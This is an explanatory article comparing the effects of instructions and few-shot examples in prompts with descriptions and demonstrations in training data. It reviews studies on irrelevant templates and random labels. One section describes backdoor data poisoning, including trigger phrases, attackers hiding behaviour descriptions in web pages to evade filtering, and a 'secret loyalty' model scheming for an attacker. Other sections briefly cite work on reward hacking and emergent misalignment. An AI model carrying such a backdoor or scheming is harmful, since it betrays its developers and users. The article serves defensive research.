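# Instructions and examples in prompts as a guide to descriptions and demonstrations in training data

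## Telling a model something in its prompt or in its training data

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and on its prompt, which is the text a user or developer supplies when using it. People can change the model's behaviour by changing either.

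Researchers have found that language models often do well at a task even when the instruction in the prompt is irrelevant or the worked examples have random labels. Training data also contain descriptions and demonstrations of behaviour, which raises the question of whether errors in them matter as little. This question matters most for data poisoning, in which someone places material in training data to give the trained model a behaviour its developer does not want.

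### One message in four places

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to answer in French, whatever the language of the question. The developer can describe the behaviour or give examples of it, in either the prompt or the training data.

| | In the prompt | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Description** | An instruction: "Answer in French." | Documents, such as a news article, saying that the assistant answers in French |
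| **Demonstration** | Few-shot examples: several English questions, each with a French reply, placed before the new question | Training dialogues in which a user asks in English and the assistant replies in French |

An instruction is text in a prompt that states the task, and few-shot examples are input-output pairs that come before the question. In training data, a description is a statement about how a model behaves or should behave, and a demonstration is a training example in which the behaviour occurs. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) uses "description" and "demonstration" in much the same way, for two kinds of fine-tuning data.

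Text in a prompt changes a model's output through in-context learning, which leaves the weights as they were. If an instruction is deleted from the prompt, its effect disappears. Training data works through in-weights learning, in which training changes the weights, and the text that caused the change is absent when someone later uses the model.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) measured in-context and in-weights learning separately. They trained small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. To test in-context learning, they showed characters that were absent from training and reassigned the labels in each sequence, so that only the context could supply the answer. To test in-weights learning, they asked about a familiar character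 that did not appear in the context, so the model had to rely on its weights. In most of their runs, when one kind of learning improved, the other got worse.

In-weights learning happens at several stages. Pretraining builds the model from a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. One common form, instruction tuning, covers many tasks and presents each with a written instruction. In another, synthetic document finetuning, developers train the model on generated web-like documents that assert or imply a chosen claim. The French news article is an example of such a document.

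### Which tokens carry loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model this is usually the next-token loss, which at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, suppose each word in "The assistant answers in French" is one token. If the model gives "French" a probability of 0.02 after the first four words, the loss at that position is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. The training algorithm computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and shifts the weights in the direction that makes "French" more probable there.

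Developers can exclude chosen tokens from the training loss, which is called masking. The excluded tokens are conditioning text, which the model only reads, and the rest are target text, which it is trained to predict. Conditioning text still affects training because the model's predictions of the target depend on it.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the choice as a pair of weights. For one training example with prompt tokens $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and response tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, their loss is

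$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda_r \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big],$$

where $N$ counts the tokens whose weight is not zero. Ordinary instruction tuning sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$, so the prompt is pure conditioning text. Continued pretraining sets both to 1. The method in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) is close to the latter, since it counts instruction and completion alike and leaves out only the fixed template tokens around them.

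The usual setting is a convention that apparently doesn't work very well. Chatterjee and colleagues tested 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the usual setting didn't give the best average score on their five benchmarks for any of them. They also found that fine-tuning on the prompts alone, with no loss on any response, often improved instruction following over the base model.

With the usual conventions, the four cells of the French example look like this:

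| | Conditioning text | Target text, which carries the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | "Answer in French." and the user's question | None, since no training takes place |
| Few-shot examples in the prompt | The example questions, their French replies and the new question | None, since no training takes place |
| Documents in training data | For each token, the words before it | Every token of the document, including the word "French" |
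| Dialogues in training data | The user's English question | Every token of the French reply |

Reducing the loss on the dialogues directly makes French replies more probable, because the words being predicted are French. The documents contain English words about French, which a model could in principle predict perfectly while still answering in English.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, give the two losses separate names. Let $s$ be the text of an instruction, $c$ a context that points to it (a task name, say), $x$ an input and $y$ the right output. Then

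$$L_{\text{decl}} = -\log p(s \mid c), \qquad L_{\text{exec}} = -\log p(y \mid c, x).$$

The declarative loss rewards a model for reproducing an instruction, and the execution loss rewards it for carrying the instruction out. In experiments with Python programs and artificial grammars, reducing the declarative loss did not by itself teach a model to carry out the instruction. Whether a model learned to do so depended on the rest of its training data, particularly whether other instructions came with worked examples.

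Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a real experiment very close to the French documents. In *Taken out of context*, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including "Pangolin", which responds in German. The training data contained no German replies. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time when a prompt named the chatbot, compared with 2% before training, a difference they attributed to noise. Paraphrasing each description in 300 ways raised the figure to 17%. Even small models could learn to recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but acting on it was harder.

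Telling a model something in its training data has a weak effect when it takes up only a handful of sentences, but larger amounts of description can change the model's behavior. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on two corpora of roughly 92 and 150 million tokens. The documents discussed reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request) without demonstrating it, and they changed how often most of the trained models did it.

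A description in training data can also serve as conditioning text, a case the table leaves out. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put a fact at the start of each training example and computed the loss only on the document after it, which assumed the fact was true. This teaches the model to go along with whatever fact appears in that position. Similarly, if "Answer in French" appeared before every French reply in a fine-tuning set but was excluded from the loss, the model could learn to reply in French when given that instruction and in English otherwise. Inoculation prompting uses this effect by adding a prompt during training that explains an unwanted behaviour, so that the model generalizes less from that behaviour.

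### Poisoned data and the cost of testing it

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of examples in either pretraining or fine-tuning data. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

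Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider nation-states the most likely to poison training data, and also list company insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations. Outsiders can reach pretraining data by posting text on the public web, though they cannot know whether it will pass the developer's filters. The data for later stages come mostly from private sources, so poisoning them generally takes inside access. The worst long-term case on their list is a secret loyalty, in which a model schemes on the attacker's behalf across many situations without needing a trigger.

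An attacker could use either row of the first table. To make an assistant switch to French at a trigger phrase, the attacker could plant dialogues in which the phrase comes before a French reply, or web pages saying that the assistant switches to French when it sees the phrase. A developer who searched the data for replies that change language would find the dialogues but miss the web pages. Meinke and Evans raised this possibility as speculation in 2023, suggesting that an attacker might declare certain inputs equivalent to the trigger phrase. Their experiments did not include an attacker, and the descriptions they used had small effects.

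Training experiments are expensive. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and, at the standard ratio of data to model size, 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They studied follow-up questions by resuming training from a half-trained public model, citing the cost of full pretraining. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but as Sutradhar and Roger point out, synthetic document finetuning still needs a new run for every set of facts. A prompt experiment needs no training, because the researcher only changes a few words and runs the same model again.

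### The inference from prompts to training data

Given that difference in cost, it is tempting to let prompt experiments stand in for training experiments. The inference would go:

> Altering X in a prompt changes the model's output little. So altering X in training data changes the trained model's behaviour little.

X might be the wording of an instruction or the labels on few-shot examples. In studies of labels, researchers compare gold (correct) labels with random labels and with flipped labels, which consistently replace the right answer with a wrong one.

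People also infer that what works in a prompt should work in training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) saw a "straightforward case" for expecting training documents to do the job of an inoculation prompt, partly because the same content already worked in context. They found that the documents failed.

This argument by analogy is only as strong as the match between the two situations. At a minimum, the alteration must affect the same part of the text, the text must supply the same kind of signal, and the model must start from the same prior.

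When comparing prompts with training data, it is easy to confuse conditioning text with target text. Few-shot labels in a prompt are conditioning text, while the labels in an ordinary fine-tuning set are target text and carry all of the loss. An experiment with random labels in the prompt is therefore not directly comparable to fine-tuning on random labels. A closer counterpart would be a training example whose masked prompt contains the randomly labelled pairs and whose target is a correct answer. Instructions are easier to compare, because instruction tuning normally keeps them as conditioning text too. But findings about instructions would not automatically extend to training on a document that describes the assistant, because the description is then the target.

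The same words can affect a model differently in its prompt than in its training data. A model may give little weight to a wrong label in its prompt if the rest of the prompt makes the task clear. When that label is target text in training, the gradient raises its probability whether or not it makes sense, and repeated copies raise it further. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same data in context and through finetuning, and found that the models often generalized more flexibly from context.

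Prompting and training can also differ in the model's prior, meaning what it already finds probable before it meets the new text. Prompt experiments normally use finished models. Five English questions with French replies help such a model identify a task it already knows, rather than teaching it French. Researchers call this task recognition, and they use task learning to mean picking up a new input-output rule from the examples. If a prompt only has to support recognition, a good deal of it can be wrong without much harm. Early in pretraining, the model may not know any French yet, so the data have to teach it. Fine-tuning is closer to prompting because it starts from a pretrained model.

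How a model uses its prompt also depends on its earlier training. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found that transformers trained on simple artificial data generalized mostly by similarity to the examples when using information in context, and more by rules when using information stored in weights. In models pretrained on natural language, in-context generalization was also strongly rule-based, and more so in larger models. A result from prompting one model may therefore not hold even when prompting another. The result with the German-speaking chatbot has the same limitation. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-3 was already familiar with tasks like answering in German, and that a task with no examples in pretraining would be a harder test.

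## Prompts with irrelevant or misleading instructions

The best-known evidence that instructions matter little comes from Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They replaced good instructions with irrelevant or misleading ones, and many language models learned the task about as quickly as before. Most of the models were fine-tuned on correctly labelled examples, so the study is better evidence about fine-tuning than about how models use instructions, although people usually cite it as a finding about prompts.

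### Five kinds of template

The task was textual entailment, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second. One pair in the main dataset has the premise "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the hypothesis "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq". The right answer is no. Guessing gets about half the pairs right.

A template is the text that joins the premise to the hypothesis. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds and fixed the wording before the main tests so that they couldn't choose the ones they preferred afterwards. By default, the model had to answer "yes" or "no".

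| Kind | What the added text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Describes the entailment task | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? |
| Moderately misleading | Asks for a related task | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? |
| Extremely misleading | Asks for an unrelated task | {premise} Is this a sports news? {hypothesis} |
| Irrelevant | Makes an unrelated remark | {premise} Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "{hypothesis}"? |
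| Null | Adds nothing | {premise} {hypothesis} |

Most of the models learned through fine-tuning. The researchers took between 4 and 256 labelled examples, put each one in the same template, and trained the model to produce the right answer word, going over the examples up to 30 times. They then tested the model on new pairs in the same template. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a small model that fills in blanks; several sizes of T5, which turns one text into another; and T0, a version of T5 already instruction-tuned on other tasks. T0++ is a T0 model trained on more datasets.

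GPT-3 was the only model given its examples in the prompt, 16 at a time, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service was too restrictive. In a zero-shot test, with no examples, every model outside the T0 family scored barely above chance, so the zero-shot comparison is effectively between T0 models.

### Results by model

The last column of this table lists the kinds of template that did significantly worse than the instructive ones.

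| Model | Parameters | Labelled examples | Significantly worse than instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 235 million | 4 to 256, in training | Moderately misleading, null |
| T5 | 770 million | 4 to 256, in training | None |
| T5 | 3 billion | 4 to 256, in training | Moderately misleading, null |
| T0 | 3 billion | 4 to 256, in training | Extremely misleading, null |
| T5 | 11 billion | 16, in training | Both misleading kinds, null |
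| T0 | 11 billion | 16, in training | Extremely misleading, null |
| T0++ | 11 billion | 16, in training | Moderately misleading, null |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 16, in the prompt | Null |
| T0 | 3 billion | None | Null |
| T0 | 11 billion | None | Extremely misleading, irrelevant, null |
| T0++ | 11 billion | None | All four other kinds |

Whenever a model had labelled examples, irrelevant templates did about as well as instructive ones. ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 70.2% with instructive templates and 72.9% with irrelevant ones, compared with 65.2% for moderately misleading templates and 63.2% for null ones. By 128 examples, the moderately misleading templates had almost caught up, at 77.4% against 78.3%. Misleading templates hurt most models, but which kind hurt more followed no consistent pattern.

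T0++ at zero shots is the exception, because it did better with instructive templates than with any other kind, as one would expect of a model that uses its instructions. Still, it scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. Webson and Pavlick calculate that a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7%, since all the sentences are grammatical. When the template contained a remark about Middle English losing its inflections, T0++ scored 72%. It had probably recognized the familiar format of two sentences and a yes-or-no question, even though its instruction tuning did not include entailment.

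The poor results of the null templates suggest that the irrelevant ones were contributing something, perhaps partly through their punctuation. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and ended with a question mark, as if asking about it. When the researchers removed these marks, ALBERT and T0 did substantially worse with irrelevant templates, while their results with instructive templates barely changed. T5 showed no such drop. Some null templates did work for ALBERT, which learned nearly as fast with them as with an average instruction if the blank for the answer sat between the premise and the hypothesis.

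The answer words mattered far more than the wording of the instructions. Webson and Pavlick also trained models to answer with near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree", with arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and with "yes" and "no" reversed. With ALBERT's best instructive template and 32 examples, reversing "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned much faster when it answered "yes" or "no" to a template asking whether the paragraph starts with "the" than when it answered "cat" or "dog" to a proper instruction. Even with "agree" and "disagree", models did worse than with "yes" and "no" until they had 256 examples.

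### What correct labels hide

The study shows that an instruction adds little when a model has trained on 32 correctly answered pairs, because the correct labels already convey the task. It doesn't show that instructions have no effect. Webson and Pavlick argue that models don't simply ignore the template, because if they did, misleading and null templates would have done as well as the rest.

In the fine-tuning runs, the template was conditioning text and the answer word was target text. The models performed well despite bad conditioning text, but learned slowly when the target text clashed with what they already associated with the question. The reversed answer words meant the same thing in training and at test, so the runs that used them tested how fast a model learns an awkward but consistent code, not how wrong labels affect it. Min and colleagues (2022) tested wrong labels using examples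 in the prompt, and found that random labels often did little harm.

Two features of the design limit what a developer worried about poisoned data can learn from the study. First, the irrelevant sentence accompanied every example, whatever the answer, so the model could not use it to predict the answer. A backdoor trigger may be just as irrelevant to the task, but it appears only alongside the behaviour the attacker wants, so training rewards the model for relying on it. Second, the study tested each model with the template it had trained on, so it does not show how a model trained with bad instructions would respond to good ones.

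### The useful part of an instruction

Longer instructions let researchers test which parts affect performance. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) used 876 tasks, each with a written definition. They sorted the text of these definitions into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input, descriptions of the output and lists of the permitted labels. They then retrained their models with one kind or another removed from the definitions, and tested them on unfamiliar tasks with the same content removed. Kung and Peng (2023) also trained models on altered definitions.

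The scores below are for their largest model, a T5 with 3 billion parameters. They measure overlap with the reference answer, out of 100.

| Definition in training and testing | Classification tasks | Text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| No description of the input | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| No information about labels | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| Full text with the words shuffled | 64.1 | 37.3 |
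| Only basic facts about the task and its labels | 73.4 | 39.2 |
| None | 55.6 | 36.0 |

On classification tasks, the rest of the definition did not help once the information about labels was removed. A bare form giving the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels did slightly better than the full prose. Removing the list of labels lowered scores by 15.9 points on average when the labels were new to the model, but did not lower them when the model had seen the labels in training. For labels seen in training, removing the explanation of what they meant lowered scores by 13.2 points. As in the earlier result about answer words, these models used the instruction mainly to learn what the answer should look like.

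Yin and colleagues also found that they could delete about 60% of the words in the definitions and raise the 3-billion-parameter model's score by about 3 points. Their procedure kept a deletion only if the score didn't fall, so some of that gain probably comes from selection. As in the entailment study, the models also had help from examples, with two worked examples in every prompt. The larger model made more use of secondary details about input and output. Removing them lowered its score by about 1.5 points but didn't lower the score of the 770-million-parameter T5.

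Experiments on prompts alone had similar results. In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) added explanations to few-shot examples. According to Webson and Pavlick's summary, the explanations helped, but whether the instruction described the task made no difference. Webson and Pavlick also cite an earlier finding that good examples helped GPT-3 most and a definition helped only mildly.

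### Irrelevant and wrong instructions in current models

Nobody would use these models now. The finding about irrelevant text has held up fairly well, but the one about misleading instructions mostly hasn't, except in very small models.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for irrelevant prompts that work well. A language model wrote candidate prompts about tone, ritual or persona, a filter rejected any that used vocabulary from the task, and a search kept and varied the ones that scored best. On seven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy with the resulting prompts, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompting methods. For three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did about as well as the best alternative.

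This result needs some discounting because the search selected prompts for accuracy, so they aren't typical irrelevant prompts. The standard methods also did oddly badly with the 27B model, scoring 18% to 34% on one mathematics benchmark, and some of the gap may come from the length or format of the answers. But the basic point is easy to believe, because a mathematics question already makes clear what the model should do, just as the labelled examples did in 2021.

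Batorski and colleagues also found prompts that pushed models towards the first option in a list, often more strongly than the direct instruction to always pick it. The model that wrote these prompts was told to use themes of primacy, so it is hard to call them irrelevant. Even so, text with no stated connection to the task may not be harmless.

An instruction that openly contradicts the usual task is a harder test. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models, without worked examples, to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a sum. For questions that a model got right under normal instructions, they counted how often it still gave the right answer despite the new instruction. On a reading-comprehension test, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so 96% of the time, and the largest,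 with 27 billion, did so 4% of the time. Across three sentiment datasets, the smallest model did so 94% to 98% of the time and the largest 2% to 9%.

So the smallest model of 2026 still behaves rather like T0++, performing the familiar task whatever the instruction, while a mid-sized one usually follows the instruction. Between those sizes, the result depends heavily on wording. The 9-billion-parameter model failed to reverse the sentiment of financial news 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three phrasings. Larger models don't always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27B model ignored the instruction to double more often than the 9B model did (18% against 5%). These experiments covered a single model family with its reasoning mode switched off. They also don't settle how a current model would respond to the 2021 templates, because "Choose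 an incorrect option" is much blunter than "Is this a sports news?"

The training data is one likely reason for the failures. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of eight kinds of counterintuitive instruction, attributes the failures to habits from fine-tuning, where requests for deliberately wrong answers or misspelt text are rare. If that's right, a model's insensitivity to an instruction depends partly on which instructions it was trained on, and a developer could change it.

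Current models can also follow misleading instructions too readily. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five code models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 538 Python problems with a bug to fix. Some prompts included a correct diagnosis of the bug, some included a plausible but wrong one, and some left the model to find the cause itself. The wrong diagnosis produced the lowest pass rates, and for the three open-weight models it was clearly worse than no diagnosis. The code contained the evidence needed to reject the wrong diagnosis, much as the labels did in the entailment study, but here the misleading prompts did considerable harm to performance.

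When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the same models whether the wrong diagnosis was right, the models overwhelmingly labeled it incorrect. The researchers conclude that the models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway. That conclusion may be too strong, because the check, as they describe it, used only wrong diagnoses, so a model inclined to label everything incorrect would have passed. They also ran the models with little or no reasoning, although more reasoning didn't help in a smaller follow-up.

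Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, found that even the most advanced models they tested often failed to do what the user wanted when the text they had to process looked like an instruction. This happened although the prompts marked off the task from the input. The problem is nearly the reverse of the 2021 worry, because the models responded to an instruction they should have treated as data.

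The sensitivity to answer words seems to have persisted more. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models simple directives and varied the format of the answer labels. Adding three examples raised the share of acceptable labels for only 12 of the 20, with no steady trend by model size.

### When the instruction and the examples disagree

In the entailment study, models given a bad instruction and good examples usually followed the examples. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested this conflict more directly. A user asked the model to answer every question in a certain way, such as with "USA". The researchers then wrote 1 to 50 turns in which the assistant did something else, such as answering "EU". Finally, the user asked a new question, and the researchers recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern in the earlier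 turns.

They tested 13 models. When the answer was a fixed word or phrase, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time on average, over all lengths of conversation. After three contrary turns, only six of the 13 still followed it more than half the time. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49%, and Qwen3 235B 1%. Scores on a standard science benchmark did not predict these rates. Testing only one of these models could therefore have given a misleading picture of how often models follow such instructions.

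Instructions did better when the answers were full responses, such as translations into Russian where the earlier turns were in French, and the average rose to 43%. Camassa and Shiller tested three of the models to find out why. When the models sorted questions into "science" and "humanities", which requires reading the questions but produces one-word answers, they were about as easily swayed as with fixed answers. When they wrote varied facts about a fixed topic, which requires no attention to the question, they followed the instruction at least as well as in the translation tasks. The variety of the output therefore seems to matter more than engagement with the question, probably because a model's copying mechanisms can easily repeat one word. If so, experiments with one-word labels, which include most of the older work on few-shot examples, overstate how much examples influence longer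 answers.

The content of an instruction also affected how often models followed it. Despite contrary examples in the prompt, models kept saying "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions that fitted its training, which included true statements as well as helpful ones, and 6% of instructions that didn't. Models also followed instructions more often when they could reason first. Reasoning raised the share of fixed-answer instructions that Hermes-4 70B followed from 2% to 68%, though the model sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

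A contradiction can take effect much sooner than this. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word in a gap that fit its new meaning from 0% to 59%. A single sentence using "mouse" in its normal sense then made "mouse" the preferred answer again. The same kind of sentence had almost no effect without the instruction, so testing it alone could lead to the wrong conclusion that the model doesn't use it.

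Contradictory instructions earlier in a conversation have a similar effect. *IHEval* (2025) tested whether models followed formatting rules in a system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Their scores fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the conversation contradicted those rules.

Conflicts between instructions and examples also affect safety. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that narrow sets of bad examples in a prompt can lead a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. With 16 examples, this happened in 1% to 24% of answers, depending on the model and the subject, and it sometimes happened with as few as two. Larger models were typically more susceptible. An instruction to put safety first reduced the misbehaviour, and an instruction to put the context first increased it. Here the instruction changed how much the examples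 influenced the model, a larger effect than the 2021 results suggested.

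## Few-shot examples with random or reversed labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that language models often did almost as well when the examples in the prompt had random labels as when they had correct ones. Later studies found that this depends on the task, the model and the number of examples, and that labels that are wrong in a consistent way can reverse a model's answers.

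### Random labels on 26 datasets

Each prompt contained 16 examples, followed by a new input for the model to label. Sixteen of the datasets were classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech, and ten were multiple choice. In the random condition, the researchers chose each example's label at random from the permitted labels, so on a task with two labels, about half of the examples still had the right one.

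They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and got answers from each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label $y$ that is most probable after the input $x$. The channel method puts the label first and picks the one that makes the input most probable:

$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid \text{examples}, x) \qquad\qquad \text{channel: } \arg\max_y\, p(x \mid \text{examples}, y)$$

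Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all of the twelve combinations of model and method. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The drop also stayed small when the researchers varied the number of examples or used more natural templates.

Min and colleagues then made every label wrong. In three of the four set-ups, the examples still provided 92% to 100% of their usual benefit over no examples. The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks.

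Random labels hurt MetaICL the least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Its developers had trained this version of GPT-2 on many datasets to learn from examples in a prompt. Min and colleagues suggest that the training pushed it towards simpler features of the examples, such as their format, rather than making it rely more on the labels.

### What the examples contribute

If the pairing of inputs and labels adds so little, something else must explain why examples help. Min and colleagues identified four things that examples provide and measured the effect of removing each one. They used nine of the datasets for every experiment except the main comparison with random labels.

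| What the examples provide | How the researchers removed it | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Input-label mapping: which label goes with which input | Random labels | Loss of 0 to 5 points |
| Input distribution: what kind of text to expect | Random sentences from another source instead of real inputs | Loss of 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Label space: which labels are possible | Random English words as labels | Direct method: loss of 5 to 16 points. Channel method: loss of 0 to 2 points, sometimes a gain |
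| Format: inputs paired with labels | Inputs alone, or labels alone | About as bad as having no examples, or worse |

Examples in the right format could keep most of their benefit even when much of their content was useless. With MetaICL and the direct method, random sentences paired with random labels kept 95% of the benefit of real examples in classification and 82% in multiple choice. Such a prompt contains no correct information about any input, but it shows the model which answers are possible and where to put one.

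The label space mattered for the direct method, where the model has to produce the label, but hardly at all for the channel method, where it only receives the label as input. This resembles the difference between target text and conditioning text in training. It also fits Webson and Pavlick's finding that answer words mattered far more than the wording of an instruction.

Min and colleagues conclude that these models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up the relationship between inputs and labels. The models already associated a favourable review with the word "positive", and the examples helped them apply that association. The researchers add that models might not handle a task this way if its labels don't match anything from pretraining.

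They also report exceptions, such as a financial sentiment dataset on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. With the direct method, three of the models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with gold labels. Random labels can't do much harm to a model that is already guessing, so these results make the average drop smaller.

### Larger effects in other set-ups

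Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found much larger effects with a slightly different set-up. They measured accuracy separately on each of 17 classification datasets. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between gold labels and entirely wrong ones.

To measure how much labels mattered, they varied the percentage of correct labels, $s$, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

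$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels that become wrong. It averaged about 0.31 in their set-up and ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 across individual datasets. On a task with two labels, where random labels are wrong half the time, the average slope implies a loss of about 15 points, several times the average loss that Min and colleagues found.

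Yoo and colleagues found low slopes mainly where the model could barely do the task. The channel method also lowered the slope, and half of the original results came from it, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

They also proposed a ratio that compares the harm from random labels with the benefit of having examples:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{none}}}.$$

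Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 80% with gold labels and 70% with random labels. Random labels lower the score by only 10 points, but that is a third of the 30 points gained from examples with gold labels.

Accuracy can also hide changes in a model's confidence, because an answer counts as right whether the model gives it a probability of 0.95 or 0.55. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore also measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. They tested prompts of every length up to the models' limits, which allowed as many as 140 examples.

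One experiment gave LLaMA-2-70B labelled film reviews from the SST-2 dataset and gradually raised the share of random labels. The log likelihood was already clearly worse at 20%, the smallest share tested, while accuracy stayed fairly steady until about 60%. A random label on a two-way task is right about half the time, so even at 60% random labels, only about 30% of the labels were wrong.

When all the labels were random, the same model lost 34.8 points of accuracy on SST-2 with the maximum number of examples. It lost 24 to 30 points on four other tasks, on hate speech, financial sentiment, news topics and subjective language. On four tasks that required comparing two sentences, it lost 4 to 20 points.

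Kossen and colleagues give four possible reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little harm from random labels: the earlier study did not measure probabilities, it always used 16 examples, only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and some of its tasks may have been too hard for the models. The number of examples probably matters a good deal, since the harm grew as prompts got longer. The effect of model size is less regular than Kossen and colleagues suggest. On SST-2, random labels lowered the score of LLaMA-2 by 28.4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 19.8 points at 13 billion.

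### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

It may seem odd that larger models, which are better at most things, often suffer more from random labels. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain this by separating task recognition from task learning. A model that only recognizes the task uses the inputs and the labels but not the way they are paired:

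$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Shuffling the labels among the examples would make no difference to such a model. A model capable of task learning can also pick up a new pairing.

To measure the two abilities, Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A model can use both abilities when the prompt has gold labels, but only task recognition when the labels are random. In the third kind, they replaced the labels with abstract symbols such as "0" and "1", reassigned the symbols for every prompt, and gave no hint about the task in the instructions, so a model had to work out from the pairs what each symbol meant.

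The experiments used models from three families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and 16 classification datasets. When the labels were random, scores hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, scored about 10 points above chance.

When the labels were abstract symbols, however, extra examples helped large models a lot but small ones hardly at all. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with abstract symbols as with gold labels. Random labels therefore hurt larger models more, because those models benefit more from correct labels.

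The experiment with symbols doesn't quite prove that models learn new tasks, because a model might recognize that the reviews differ in sentiment and simply attach "0" to the negative ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

Kossen and colleagues devised a task that makes this explanation less plausible. They collected 109 private messages between two of them and asked models to identify who wrote each one. The models had never seen these messages in training and could not have known how these two people write to each other. All but one of the models still did better than guessing. They may have recognized the general task of identifying authors, but they had to learn the difference between these two writers from the prompt.

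### Flipped labels

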